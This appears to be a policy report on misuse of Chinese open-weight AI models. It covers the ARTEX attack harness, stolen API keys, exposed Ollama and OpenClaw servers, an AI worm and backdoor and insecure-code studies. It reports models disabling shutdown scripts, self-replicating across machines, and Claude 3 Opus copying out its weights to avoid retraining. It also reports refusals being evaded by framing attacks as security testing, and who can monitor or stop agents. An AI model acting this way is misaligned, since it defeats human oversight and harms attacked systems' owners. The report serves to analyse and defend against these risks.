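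The broadest finding comes from the FBI's November alert, which said that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX installations known to belong to attackers, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI said this was because the models were capable enough, were relatively cheap, and showed no visible guardrails when the user presented the work as penetration testing. In laboratory tests, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also accepted attack work that looked like a security researcher's job. But the FBI gave no figures for how common the models were, and the installations investigators examined may not be typical.

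It is also unclear how the attackers reached DeepSeek's models. The FBI says that ARTEX connects to "external LLM providers", which suggests that many attackers used DeepSeek's own service or another company hosting its models, though a self-hosted model could probably be connected in the same way. If most attackers used a hosted service rather than a private copy that nobody could monitor, a company could have seen their requests and cut them off. The failure would then lie partly with that company's checks.

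### Closed models and stolen accounts

Attackers were using closed models for hacking well before ARTEX existed. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* recounts Anthropic's report on how it disrupted an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002. Agents mapped the targets' systems, exploited weaknesses, moved from one machine to another and analysed what they found. ARTEX automates essentially the same work. Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the operation from starting, but the company could detect it, intervene and tell the public.

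The attackers in the Korean case and in the one Deepwatch describes also used Claude, so access to a good open-weight model doesn't make attackers give up closed ones. They seem to choose whichever model suits each task. They need an account to use a closed model, and many steal one. A company that uses a model through an API has a key, a long password that its software sends with each request, and anyone who has the key can use the model at the company's expense.

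Amazon studied groups that had made a business of stealing access to AI models. Greig reports that they used ARTEX to do this on a large scale, and used the stolen keys to run the models that found more keys. Amazon's decoy servers caught agents searching for keys in LiteLLM and Dify, two programs that companies use to connect their software to AI models, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. The decoys recorded the attackers' methods, but they can't show how many real companies lost keys.

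In a smaller experiment, described in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) left fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoy machines. One operator took 53 of them over six days. Within ten seconds of a theft, the operator would try to use the credentials on the cheapest AI model that Amazon sells, presumably to check that they worked. The operator's script also looked for files where OpenAI and Anthropic customers keep their keys.

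Keys for AI services made up only about 5% of the secrets that password-stealing programs took from infected machines, and most were for OpenAI, according to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026). But one working key can be enough for a campaign, at least until its owner notices the bill or the provider notices the activity.

### Why the published cases are a biased sample

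Providers of closed models can find misuse in their logs and publish it, but when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, its developer has no logs to check. Comparing published cases would therefore make closed models look more dangerous than open ones, even if criminals used both equally often.

Other biases have the opposite effect. ARTEX often labels its own traffic, and some of its users left their servers open to the internet, so investigators learned an unusual amount about people who used it with DeepSeek. A careful attacker with a quieter harness and a self-hosted model would leave much less evidence. Closed providers also choose what to publish. Anthropic benefits from showing that it catches attackers, and any provider might prefer not to mention the ones it missed.

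DeepSeek and the inference hosts could provide some of the missing evidence. If the attackers used hosted copies, whoever ran the servers may still have logs of the requests and who sent them. Those logs could show how often attackers use open-weight models through a company and how often they run their own copies. For now, a low number of proven cases of self-hosted misuse is very weak evidence of how common it is.

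### Biological and chemical weapons

No known attack or attempted attack with biological or chemical weapons appears to have involved a Chinese open-weight model. The public evidence on these weapons comes from tests. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss included a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The top models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

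Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. To make a weapon, someone also needs materials, equipment, practice and enough time to fail repeatedly without attracting attention. A model that gives good advice removes only some of these obstacles. In hacking, by contrast, an AI agent can do much of the work itself and test immediately whether it succeeded.

Developers are nevertheless finding it harder to rule out the danger. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Open-weight models have since matched Opus 4.6 in some hacking tests, but that doesn't mean they match it in biology.

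The absence of a public case involving biological weapons is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for a common crime such as hacking. Attackers scan thousands of networks a day, and their victims notice. Very few people try to make a biological weapon, and someone who asked a self-hosted model for advice might leave no trace until the police seized the computer. Even if these models considerably raised the yearly chance of a serious attack, several years could pass without one.

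### How much did the models add?

An attack that used a model might have been possible without it. The model's marginal risk, or what it added to the means people already had, depends on the alternative it is compared with. For the autumn attacks, three useful alternatives are an attacker without AI, an attacker with a closed model, and an attacker with an older open model.

The agents made the attacks much faster and larger in scale than they would have been without AI. Skilled people could have exploited the same weaknesses by hand, but not in so many places at once. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks against several targets simultaneously. The NCSC had already judged that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in systems without the latest fixes. However, this comparison measures the combined effect of AI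 and harnesses, and much of that effect would remain if every model were closed.

Closed models are the most important alternative, because attackers have been shown to use them. If nobody had published DeepSeek's weights, some of the attackers would have disguised their requests to Claude or GPT as legitimate testing, and others would have bought or stolen access. A stolen key can be cheaper than DeepSeek, since the victim pays. But stolen keys stop working when somebody notices, closed models refuse more often, and each request leaves evidence with a company that may act on it. An open-weight model is cheap and reliably available. For an agent that tries to break into thousands of systems, the large difference in price between DeepSeek's models and the best closed ones could determine how many it tries.

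Older open models are harder to assess. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and they favoured DeepSeek's small Flash models over stronger open-weight ones such as Kimi K3. This suggests that they cared more about price and whether a model would comply than about getting the most capable one, so a slightly older model might have done nearly as well. The rise that the NCSC noticed began in September, some weeks after ARTEX appeared, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro had been out since April. This timing also suggests that the harness drove the increase. But older models might still have failed, because an agent has to carry out many steps without losing track, and open-weight models have become much better at that. Nobody can yet say how old a model could be before the method stopped working. Someone could test this by running ARTEX with open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 against the same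 practice networks.

This third comparison also shares the flaw in OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss, since many small additions can add up to a large one.

### Different attackers gain different things

The added risk depends on the attacker as well as on the alternative. Zhang, who wrote the paper as a master's student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks developers of open-weight models should describe the attackers they have in mind before they test a model. The paper proposes six attributes, each divided into levels:

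- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology or network security
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure, such as laboratories or servers
- money
- time horizon, meaning how long the attacker can keep working towards the goal

Zhang compares specifying the attacker before a test to medical trials, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see the results. A developer who hasn't specified the attacker can too easily decide afterwards that the test was about a less worrying one. For gpt-oss, OpenAI specified a skilled and well-funded group. A result for that group doesn't directly show what a lone beginner could do with the model, because a beginner would need different help from it.

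CrowdStrike suspects that a 26-year-old was behind the Korean bank breaches. A person working alone has little time and no staff, so an agent that finds weaknesses and writes the code may let them attack many victims instead of one. A group such as Vapor Panda, if it works for a state, could hire people to do the same tasks, so an agent mainly helps it attack more targets with the same staff. It could also afford to run a large model privately if providers began to close its accounts. Stricter checks by hosts would therefore probably stop more lone attackers than state-backed groups.

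### What the evidence can attribute to open weights

The evidence that Chinese models were involved is fairly strong. Investigators recovered transcripts in the Vapor Panda case, and the FBI found the same preference for DeepSeek across the attackers' installations it describes. The evidence doesn't show what share of all AI-assisted attacks used these models, and no public finding links a Chinese model to the damage in the Commission and ConnectWise attacks.

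It is harder still to attribute the harm to the publication of the weights. DeepSeek could have offered the same cheap, permissive model as a closed service, and attackers could have used it through the API in the same way. But open weights make it much harder to cut attackers off, even if few have needed a private copy so far. If DeepSeek closed their accounts, they could move to an inference host with looser rules or rent processors and run the model themselves.

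## Who can see or stop an agent running on someone else's hardware?

Who can see or stop an agent depends mainly on where its model runs. If the agent sends requests to the developer's service or to another company that hosts the model, that company can read them and cut the agent off. A cloud firm that only rents out processors can switch a machine off, but it usually can't see what the model on it writes. On a privately owned machine, only the owner can directly read the model's output or shut it down. Everyone else can detect the agent only by its effects on other people's systems.

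### Four places to run the same weights

| Where the model runs | Who can log what it does | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's service | The developer | The developer, by closing the account or withdrawing the model |
| An inference host | The host, if it chooses to keep logs | The host, by closing the account |
| Rented processors | The customer. The cloud firm sees who pays, how hard the processors work and how much data moves. | The customer, or the cloud firm by shutting down the machine |
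| One's own machine | The owner | The owner, or police who seize the machine |

Moonshot AI withdrew Kimi K2.5 from its whole platform on 31 August 2026, though not from anyone who had downloaded it.

Few laws require any of these parties to watch for dangerous use. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are a partial exception, covering hosted services offered to the public in mainland China but not those offered to customers abroad. A provider that discovers a user breaking the law must act, for instance by suspending the account, and must keep records and tell the authorities.

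In the European Union, the NIS2 directive requires cloud firms to report serious incidents in their own systems. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. Neither law makes a cloud firm check what its customers' models are doing. Requiring cloud firms to verify their customers' identity would show who rented a machine but not what the model on it was for. Private individuals who run a model at home have no general duty to keep logs, although criminal law still applies to what they use the agent for.

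### How much hardware a model needs

A model normally runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the processors running it. At four bits, or half a byte, each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. A typical data-centre processor, such as Nvidia's H100, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 of them (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5).

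Eighteen H100 processors would leave only 40 gigabytes of memory for keeping track of the text the model is processing. Data centres usually install these processors in servers of eight, so a more realistic minimum is three servers, or 24 processors. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so 24 would cost $60 to $96 an hour. A criminal group could afford this for a few days, but it would have to get the processors from a company that could notice the order and cancel it.

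A model with 27 billion weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, takes up 13.5 gigabytes at four bits each. It fits on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which leaves space for the data the model handles as it runs. Anyone can buy such a card and run the model without a contract with a cloud firm. A government that supervised every large data centre could therefore learn a good deal about who runs Kimi K3 but almost nothing about who runs Qwen3.6-27B.

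A model can run even without a graphics card. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers ran a version of Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion weights, on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, or about $825 in total. The model was too large for any single box, so they split it across all 15, and it ran slowly.

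A small model can't do everything Kimi K3 can, but small models are improving quickly. Air and colleagues tested whether models could break into a server and install a copy of themselves there. Qwen3.5-35B never succeeded, but its successor Qwen3.6-35B, which has the same number of weights, succeeded in 13% of the attempts it didn't refuse. A rule that applies only to models above a certain size would therefore cover fewer of the dangerous models each year, unless governments kept lowering the limit.

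### Servers left open to the internet

Researchers can count the models people run on their own hardware only when the owners have left them open to strangers. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Its owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting, and it then accepts requests without a password.

*Silent Brothers*, the largest study of such servers, recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, carried out the study with Censys, a company that maps the internet. Just over 30% of the servers were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

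A server's location doesn't show where its models come from, and SentinelLABS did not publish an overall share for Chinese models. Meta's Llama was the most common family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. SentinelLABS found Llama and Qwen2 together on 40,694 servers, so at least 23% of all the servers had a Qwen2 model. The share of servers with a Chinese model must be higher, since this figure leaves out those that had Qwen2 without Llama. Some of the Llama models may also be versions that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model. Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, and nearly three-quarters of the compressed formats used four bits per weight.

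Just over 48% of the servers had models labeled as supporting tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk it found, because a stranger could use such a model to take actions as well as to write. Ollama's label describes what a model can do, but the server's owner still has to connect it to tools, so the share of servers running working agents is probably well below 48%. At least 201 servers ran models with standard instructions to ignore their safety training.

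The figure of 175,000 also overstates how many servers were open at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. Home internet addresses change, so some machines may have been counted more than once. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted only about 10,600 on a single day, after leaving out suspected decoys. But none of these scans can find a model whose owner kept Ollama's default setting, so they are of little use for estimating how many people run models privately.

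Later counts don't show a clear trend. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack) used the search engine Shodan to find more than 25,000 open Ollama servers in April 2026. The same search had found 1,139 in September 2025, but Shodan had become better at recognising them in the meantime. In November the security company Rapid7 found 7,675. Broader surveys give larger numbers because they include other software. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 320,102 public services across 15 programs. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a VPN company counted 36,769 exposed AI systems in September 2026, and that only 2% of them required a login.

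*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Rapid7's scan found signs of outside interference on 4,209 of the open servers, or 54.8%. On 3,091 servers, someone had added entries to the list of models that seemed to mark the server as one that obeys strangers' commands. Some entries from June were still there in November. The owners could have seen them in the list, but evidently hadn't looked or hadn't understood them.

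The scan also showed that model lists can be misleading. On 79% of the servers, the list included at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud rather than on the server. Another 1,190 servers listed GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are closed models. Rapid7 thinks these were renamed small models.

### An agent at home with its model elsewhere

Many people who run an agent on their own computer don't run the model there. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that came out in late 2025, can connect a model to the user's WhatsApp, Telegram and other accounts. In its guide to OpenClaw, Moonshot tells users to connect it to Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, and Alibaba Cloud gives similar instructions for Qwen3.8-Max. The harness has to send the result of each step to the developer's service, where the model chooses the next one. The developer can therefore see much of what the agent does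 and stop it by cancelling the user's API key.

OpenClaw helped Chinese models spread. It began offering Kimi K2.5 for free at the end of January 2026, according to The Star's *‘Value for money’* (2026). By late February, Chinese models accounted for 61% of the tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace, which China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026) attributes to demand from OpenClaw users. That traffic went through hosted services, so companies could have monitored it.

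An agent's owner can also replace the model and keep the harness. In March, Anthropic restricted ordinary subscribers' use of Claude in such harnesses. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) then explained how to switch an agent to an open model. It recommended an inference host as the fastest way to switch, and the owner's own hardware for privacy and full control. A provider that cuts off an agent may therefore stop it only until its owner sets up another model.

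Owners sometimes leave the harness open to the internet too. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels in July 2026. The count doesn't show how many an outsider could take over or which models the agents used. Exposing a control panel is more serious than exposing a bare model, because the agent behind it may already have access to its owner's email and files.

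### Agents that criminals direct

The best evidence of harm concerns agents that people deliberately use for crime, as in the attacks of autumn 2026. Some criminals don't need their own hardware. According to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, attackers have built an agent that takes over other people's exposed AI models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The victim pays for the electricity and processors, and only the victim could check the logs, but they may not know that the server is open.

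Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an AI worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks use. This one used an open-weight model on a single processor to work out a separate attack for each target. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it gained high-level access to 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20.

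When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the model there, and smaller infected devices sent their requests to that machine. Because the model ran on infected machines, no company could have cut off the worm's access to it. Cleaning one of those machines could cut off the devices that relied on it, but other copies could keep running. The worm also read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model was trained.

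The experiment shows that such a worm is possible, but not how well it would do on a defended network. The team put common security flaws on the machines and deliberately did not equip the worm to hide. Much of its success came from the harness, which supplied technical details that a small model lacks. That supports the view of Hanna Foerster, one of the researchers, that much of the danger lies in the harness.

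### Agents with careless owners

An agent can also do damage that its user never intended. Fortune (2026) reports that outsiders have tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial information and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and that other agents have deleted emails and collections of code. These failures don't depend on open weights. An agent with the same permissions running on a closed model could delete the same files, and the model's provider might not notice, because users often want files deleted.

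Open servers can also leak data. SentinelLABS points out that if a company connects an exposed model to its internal documents, a stranger could ask the model for a summary of the company's plans. In Rapid7's scan, 28% of the servers had models that people use to make documents searchable, though Rapid7 did not test whether any documents were connected.

Carelessness is easier to reduce than crime because the owner is usually the first to suffer from this kind of accident and so has a reason to prevent it. Requiring a login, limiting the agent's permissions and keeping backups would help whichever model the agent uses. Other people may also suffer, however, if the lost data is theirs.

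### Agents that resist being switched off or copy themselves

DeepSeek's models have disabled shutdown scripts in tests, but an owner who notices can still unplug the machine. That would not be enough if the agent had copied itself to other people's machines.

Open-weight models can make working copies of themselves under easy conditions. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could set up a copy on a machine it already had access to. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time. In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested a harder version in which the agent first had to break into the machine. It had to find a flaw in a website, steal a password, transfer the weights and harness, and start the copied model. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts and refused another 11 times. The larger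 but older Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 and refused another 77 times. Presenting the task as a security competition or a safety test could get around the refusals.

In a separate trial, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same on a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same on a machine in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

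The conditions were much easier than on the real internet. Each website had one simple flaw and no defences, and the password for the whole machine was stored where the website could reach it. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. They think a real agent would have most trouble finding vulnerable machines with powerful enough processors.

Cheap household devices would remove some of that difficulty. In October, Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman configured eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and told an agent on one of them to spread and set up a working model on each (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the task, reaching all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining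 them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026. They expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days, but warn that the agent could not be shut down from one central place.

Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, who objected that the researchers had designed the experiment to succeed by launching the agents themselves, telling them to spread and leaving the target machines without passwords. The objection is fair against any claim that household devices are already in danger. It matters less for the narrower finding that GLM-5.2 can do the copying once it gets in, and plenty of real devices have weak passwords or none. Anthropic sells closed models, so it also has a commercial interest in warnings about open ones.

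In all these experiments, people told the agent to copy itself. The results show what a criminal could make an agent do, but reveal little about whether an agent would try to copy itself unprompted. The evidence on that is mixed. Air and colleagues cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under pressure to keep a service running. They also note that UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although models' success rate on copying tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

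Closed models have also acted outside their instructions. In one experiment that Air and colleagues describe, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. An agent running on a closed model doesn't normally have its own weights to copy, but published weights give it another model to install and spread. When Air and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to spread, it succeeded in 81% of the attempts it didn't refuse. In some runs, it worked out unprompted that it could download the weights from Hugging Face.

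### What outsiders can notice

An agent that copies itself or attacks other computers leaves traces outside its owner's machine. Air and colleagues list such traces as large file transfers, unusual processor use, newly installed software for running models, and scanning for other computers.

The organisation under attack sees the agent's requests and can block the IP address they come from. Agents on home connections are harder to pick out, because websites tend to assume that a home IP address belongs to a person. Companies can also set up decoys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 fake model servers that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. The first malicious request came within five hours. Only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate text, and most requests checked which models and software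 the servers had. Decoys are good at detecting people who look for servers to hijack, but they can't detect someone who uses a private machine and never looks for another.

Network operators can see how much data moves and where it goes, though encryption usually hides the content. Copying Qwen3.5-122B required transferring about 119 gigabytes, which might stand out on a home connection, but a 27-billion-weight model stored at four bits per weight is no larger than many video games. An internet provider can disconnect a customer, but it needs a good reason to suspect that customer first.

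A cloud firm is better placed, because it can see when a machine suddenly starts using its processors heavily and can shut that machine down. But heavy use is often legitimate, since many customers rent these processors to run AI models. The copies that Air and colleagues studied also used different transfer methods and settings, so a cloud firm couldn't rely on one pattern to recognise them.

An agent that copies itself quickly is harder to detect and stop. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. Organisations typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. An agent that made one copy an hour could make 240 in ten days if it kept finding suitable machines.

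Even after someone notices an agent, finding the person responsible usually takes records from several companies. A website's log gives an internet address, and the provider of that address may know which customer was using it. But that customer may be another victim, whose machine the agent has taken over. SentinelLABS couldn't determine what kind of network 16 to 19% of the servers it studied belonged to, depending on the method.

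## Does it matter that the models are Chinese?

A model's Chinese origin matters little for misuse, because anyone can remove the refusals from a published model and run it unobserved, wherever its developer is based. Origin matters more to people who use the models for legitimate work. They may get censored answers, or weaker code when a prompt involves a subject the Chinese government considers sensitive, and they rely on Chinese companies for the next version. A self-hosted model can't send data to China by itself, and there is no documented case of a backdoor in a Chinese model. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, existing copies would keep working, but the best new open models would come from developers whose models are now less capable.

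### The House committees' report

The fullest official case against the models is *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published it on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month inquiry that included classified briefings. The inquiry also covered whether American open-weight models were good enough to save companies from choosing between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

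The chairmen concluded that they were not. They found that American businesses already widely use Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. They also found that much of China's progress came from distilling American models, that Beijing promotes open release to make other countries dependent, and that the risks are growing as the models improve.

Some of these risks come from publishing weights and have nothing to do with China. For example, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's warning that it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of the newest model by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) from about 95% to between 3 and 6%. OpenAI's researchers removed nearly all refusals from gpt-oss, an American model, in much the same way.

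### How American companies use the models

The committees studied three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

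Other companies have announced similar products. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters built a document-review model on Qwen, for work that Claude used to do, and that the legal technology company Harvey built one on Kimi K3.

Much of this use is hard to track because nobody has to buy the models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so spending figures would not capture their use. A company can also adapt a model, rename it and sell it inside another product, which buyers may then build into their own products. In October, the Department of Homeland Security said federal civilian agencies should remove DeepSeek's products and any built on them, according to the Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government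 Systems* (2026). An agency can remove products built on DeepSeek's only if its suppliers know what their products contain and tell the agency.

The inquiry has a political side. Chinese industry experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry an attempt to slow the spread of Chinese models. But the company cases come largely from the companies' own documents and answers, and don't depend on the chairmen's view of Beijing.

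### Data reaching China

When people use DeepSeek's app or API, their questions go to DeepSeek, but a self-hosted model can run on a computer with no internet connection. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nikkei Asia that data "simply cannot" flow back to China from a Chinese open model on the user's own infrastructure. The House committees say that hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that user data goes directly to China.

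Miller's statement is right for a model that only answers questions but too strong for an agent that can send emails or open web pages. Such an agent could send data anywhere if an attacker hijacked it or the model's developer had hidden an instruction in the weights. The owner can guard against both by limiting which addresses the agent may contact, which is sensible with any model. None of this helps someone who runs an agent at home but connects it to a model on Moonshot's own service.

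Some companies choose Chinese models for privacy reasons. Pierre Baque, whose company Neural Concept sells design software to manufacturers, told Nikkei Asia that many manufacturers in Europe and the United States use Chinese open-weight models because they don't trust OpenAI or Anthropic with critical data.

### Hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a company's name. It then does something the user doesn't want, for instance writing a security flaw into a program. Self-hosting doesn't protect against this, because the backdoor is in the weights.

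Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, called this "theoretically possible" but knew of no documented case. He said a developer would have to poison the training data with conditional triggers, which current models struggle to retain reliably.

The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring. A well-made backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it. Published weights help with the search because researchers can study the model's internal activity and test the same copy as often as they like. But nobody can tell what a model was trained to do by reading its weights, and the Chinese developers don't publish the training data, where someone might find poisoned examples. Outsiders know even less about closed models. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, pointed out that outsiders can't see those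 models' training data or check them for backdoors either.

### Insecure code

Researchers have found that some Chinese models write worse code for certain customers, which is less sinister than a backdoor. The best-known study is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks and varied a short description of who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It tried each task with 121 variations and repeated each prompt five times, for 30,250 prompts in all. A second language model graded the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it was 91% accurate at recognising vulnerable code. The researchers ran R1 from its published weights, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have affected the results.

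When the prompt didn't describe what the code was for, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a web app for Uyghurs. The app had a sign-up form and an administrators' page but never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open that page. The app had severe flaws every time the researchers repeated the request. The sites R1 made for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

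Each of the 121 variations produced only 250 answers, so chance alone could cause an eight-point gap in a few of them. Chance is less likely to explain the overall pattern, because code quality fell significantly with mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong, all subjects that the Chinese authorities treat as sensitive.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. A more plausible explanation is that political training taught the model to associate these names with bad things, and that this association also affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of side effect "emergent misalignment". If so, DeepSeek may not know about the fault, and models trained to follow other ideologies could have similar ones.

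Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* extends the finding to newer models and a broader trigger. The American defence contractor tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026, using both cloud services and locally hosted copies, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for an American federal agency, by 5%, 20% and 130%, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Claude did not. None of the models inserted a backdoor. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor.

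The 130% figure is less reliable than it looks. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, mainly because the models refused many tasks. That leaves an average of about 200 runs per model, spread over many combinations of task and customer. An increase of 5% on so few runs could easily be chance. Booz Allen also sells security services, so it benefits from the concern.

Every model sometimes writes insecure code. In Veracode's *LLMs are getting smarter but not safer* (2026), the best of 11 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced secure code 68% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last with 50%, but five others scored 53% or less, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5, beat several Western ones. A company therefore has to check generated code whichever model it uses. Ordinary benchmarks would miss the effect CrowdStrike found, because their prompts don't mention a customer.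 To guard against that effect, a company can test the model with the instructions it plans to use, or leave its name and business out of the prompt.

### Censorship

In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which China has banned, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes R1 worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then answered only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike used no outside filter, so the refusal must be in the weights. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", which gives developers a legal reason to train models to refuse such requests.

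Booz Allen looked for the same bias with paired requests, such as one for a tool to detect Chinese state hackers and one for a tool to detect Russian state hackers. It says the Chinese models always refused the request about China and accepted the one about Russia. But in its own chart, no model's average refusal rate on the China-related tasks is above 80%. The models do seem to be biased, but less consistently than Booz Allen's text suggests.

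Users can remove censorship from a self-hosted model by fine-tuning it, just as they can remove its refusals to help with crime. But they first have to notice the censorship, and they may miss it when the model gives a smooth, one-sided account of Taiwan's history instead of refusing to answer. Censorship matters a good deal for a school or a newspaper, but hardly at all for a company that summarises support calls.

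### Licence terms

In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Seth Hays argues that the greater danger is in the licences. The licence for DeepSeek's V3 leaves out a common restriction on using AI in policing, courts and asylum decisions. One of Tencent's licences forbids uses that disrespect "the social ethics and moral standards of other countries". Hays fears the clause could cover discussion of Taiwan's status or the Cultural Revolution, and says Chinese courts would decide any dispute.

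The complaint about V3 is weak, because the MIT and Apache licences, which Hays presents as straightforward, don't restrict policing either. Many well-known Chinese models use one of those two licences, neither of which contains anything like Tencent's clause. The objection to Tencent's licence is stronger, because a company could have to argue over a vague moral term in a foreign court.

The newer commercial terms may affect more companies. The House report says that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A company that chose Chinese models because they were free may have to pay to use newer ones.

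### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but many small, rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The new report warns that removing Chinese models could likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

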